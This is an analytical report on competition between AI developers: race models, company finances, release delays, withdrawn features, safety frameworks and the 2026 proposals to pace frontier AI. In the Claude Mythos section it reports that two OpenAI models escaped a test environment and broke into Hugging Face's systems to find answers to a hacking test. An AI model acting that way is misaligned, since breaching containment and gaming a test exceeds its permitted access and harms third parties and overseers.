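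| Gan | All labs know the risk | Each expects its rivals' speed correctly | Half of the industry's value |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Both players know the rule | All past choices and progress | £2 and small payments each round |

Having more rivals doesn't always prevent restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument for stopping still works with more than two firms if everyone sees every stop immediately. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and the last one left prefers to stop as well. The argument fails when firms can't see each other's progress.

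In Gan's model, adding labs can make each one race harder. Two labs would devote 11% of their computing power to capability, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would devote 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% chance. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger for any given allocation of computing power. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, a lab may race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

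All the race models assume that rivals agree on the danger, which makes disagreement about it harder to analyze. Suppose that in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, with the same figures as before, one firm puts the yearly risk at 10% and the other at 4%. The optimist is below the 5% cutoff, so it races whatever its rival does. The cautious firm is below the 15% cutoff, so it races too once it expects the optimist to race. If both had put the risk at 10%, they could have kept pace with safety. One optimistic firm can start a race that the other would have avoided. Better monitoring wouldn't stop that race, because the optimist has nothing to hide, but evidence that persuaded the optimist of the danger could.

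## What AI companies and their customers have done

In the race models, a firm that slows down gives up some profit and perhaps its lead. By late 2026 the leading AI companies were earning enough for outsiders to estimate what slowing down would cost them. They had also made enough decisions about risky products for people to compare their conduct with their leaders' statements.

### What the leaders stand to gain

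Parekh's *AI* (2026) compared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with OpenAI in late November. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and each company was worth roughly $1.2 trillion. Anthropic had committed $895 billion to computing power and OpenAI $750 billion, each about eleven times its annual revenue. They can pay for these commitments only if sales keep growing, which gives them a strong reason to keep releasing better models. Anthropic also has public shareholders to satisfy. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it joined Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history.

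One training run costs far less than this. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations then costs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $140 million,

which is less than Anthropic's revenue for one day. Most of the expense lies in the data centres, the staff and the many experiments that come before a successful run. Once a company has paid for those, holding back a finished model saves little and may give up billions of dollars in sales.

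Many specialists regard this pressure as a danger in itself. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts rated the severity of competition between developers or states at 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous AI capabilities. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that this competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Both figures are judgements about a broad category of risk rather than measurements.

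Caution can also bring commercial benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many recruits choose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why they did so. Those employers then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that while Anthropic sets this example, it is racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too.

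### Two early delays

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in stages. Two other researchers published a replica in August, and OpenAI released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Google had a capable chatbot by 2020 but kept it from the public, partly because it could give false or offensive answers. The company also wanted to protect its reputation and its very profitable search business. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed how many people wanted such a product, and about ten weeks later Google gave up its caution and announced its own chatbot.

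### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

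For most customers, Anthropic delayed the technology by about two months and redesigned it, but did not abandon it. This is still one of the clearest cases in AI of a company resisting the temptation to sell a risky product. Anthropic had a working model that it could have sold widely, and the people most at risk were the users of other companies' software. Its motives were probably mixed, since a major attack carried out with Claude could also have led to lawsuits and strict regulation.

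A head start helps defenders only if they repair their software in time, and Anthropic was soon not the only company with such a model. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one not yet released, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to pass a hacking test and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Even if Anthropic had kept its own model restricted for a year, a rival's model could still have exposed the public to much of the same danger.

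The episode also changed what Anthropic asked of governments. Before, the company had mostly supported laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices. In June, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had proved that AI models are tools of "global and national strategic consequence". Anthropic then called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block a model, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes.

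Several AI companies had already taken similar precautions in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies also changed how they released their products but kept selling them.

### Features withdrawn after harm

Companies have also withdrawn features already in use. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 differ in what prompted the withdrawal and how much it cost.

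In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days. It later acknowledged that it had launched the update because trial users seemed to like it, even though some of its expert testers had felt something was off. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI was responding to the harm or to its commercial interest, because many customers disliked the flattery and an older version was ready to replace the update.

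Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025. Parents had sued the company over harm to their children, including a 14-year-old who killed himself. The company gave up business with the ban, but minors made up less than a tenth of its users, and further lawsuits could have cost it more than the minors' business was worth.

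In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI restricted its Grok chatbot after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. It first limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, which kept the feature profitable. It blocked edits that undressed real people only after two countries had cut off access to Grok and regulators elsewhere had opened investigations.

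The companies acted after the harm had become public, and each kept its main product on sale. Concern for others may have played a part in all three decisions, but Character.AI and xAI were also under legal pressure, so their decisions are better evidence of the effects of liability and regulation than of voluntary restraint. Cases like these are also the easiest to find, so the sample is biased in the same way as Chappidi and Singh's collection of abandoned systems.

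### What safety frameworks say about rivals

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they will manage severe risks. Several of these frameworks allow for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful.

OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its precautions protect society effectively only if other developers take similar ones.

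In its original policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, the new policy calls for a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

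This condition makes some sense, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model only the leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. But the condition is weak when two companies are level, since each can say that it isn't the leader. In November Parekh gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models the same capability score. A rival's recklessness is also a poor reason to lower standards if a second dangerous system would add to the harm. OpenAI's framework addresses this by requiring that overall risk not rise meaningfully, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the requirement.

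Laws that require companies to have a framework may not add much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy. He doubts that regulators could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game.

### Customers and voters

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half of the population used AI in some countries, while probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These gaps are weak evidence of restraint, because many people who don't use AI may lack good access to it or may not expect to gain from it.

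Customers also have little power to slow AI development on their own. An office worker who gives up a chatbot loses its help and has no noticeable effect on how fast companies develop the next model. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to the risks, but gave developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most of the responsibility for addressing them. Someone who worries about AI can therefore keep using it and vote for limits on it without contradicting themselves. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have already proposed one such limit, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

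### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 people listed on the letter's website include Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace.

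The letter did not commit its signatories to slowing down. According to The Decoder, they want the ability to slow development, not an immediate pause, and they disagree among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

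In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed starting with independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually including China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

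On 30 November Amodei published a second essay outlining American legislation. If Congress passed it, companies would have to assess risks before training a powerful model, using it internally or selling it. Outside testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. After training a new model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop a successor. Regulators could also stop a company from passing a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

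Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months. If each waiting period delayed American progress by its full length and China kept its pace, the lead would be gone after two or three generations of models. But Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian suspects that the actual size of the lead matters little, because nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough.

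A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But their proposal does not currently bind any company, including OpenAI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

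### What to measure

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it to be a useful assistant. If a model gives probability p to the word that comes next, its loss on that word is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct word a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2.

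Pachocki published OpenAI's record on this measure in November. He acknowledged that it would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's record in return and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

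His main objection is that loss misses what models learn in the second stage of training. In that stage, called reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. Kaplan illustrates this with four OpenAI models, using OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's own version of a general capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
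| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that stopped companies at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on loss alone might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

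These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than some headlines implied. Kaplan would also track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that auditors inside the companies would verify the figures. Kaplan's article doesn't commit Anthropic to a particular limit either.

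### What the companies did meanwhile

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". The pause followed an agent's escape from a test environment, so it was partly a response to an accident. OpenAI also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

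Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted this and that the company will wait longer if its security is still inadequate in January. It has moved, or is moving, more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to safety and security. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

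A rough calculation suggests what the training delay might cost. If the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20%, having it six weeks later would give up

$81 billion × 0.20 × 6/52 ≈ $1.9 billion

in sales. The true cost could be higher if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. It could also be lower, because smaller research projects are continuing, as UA.News notes, and the idle chips could serve paying customers in the meantime. Even the full $1.9 billion is only about 2% of a year's revenue. The delay is costly enough to be more than a gesture, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a large loss.

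Both companies kept releasing frontier models after September, saying they meant to slow down, not stop. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month it announced the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, says that Anthropic has since paused new general releases until it can detect misuse better. La Nación does not list the pause among the company's measures, so it is less certain than the training delay. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, although the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had endorsed the call to slow down.

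### Doubts about the motives

Some critics think AI companies want rules to keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. Le Pogam argues that the leading AI companies can afford many lawyers, so rules aimed only at them would let them write the rules and shut others out. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

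This charge is stronger against some of the proposals than others. Audits and risk reports cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one. But the framework Anthropic published in June would exempt most start-ups, because it would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A limit on capability would hurt the leading companies most, because it would stop them while others caught up.

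Others read Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering. He had a clear interest in presenting the company as powerful and responsible. The training delay fits this reading less well, because he announced it eleven days after the shares began trading, when it could no longer raise the offer price. Anthropic had also repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. A good reputation still helps it recruit staff and win customers, so self-interest and concern for safety may both have influenced the delay.

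Other critics accept that the companies are worried but think they propose too little. Casar wants a ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control, whereas Amodei calls even a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would recognise that point or why it would then stop.

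Outside evaluators could help answer such doubts, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give them the same kind of access that employees have. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have given evaluators some access, but less than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.
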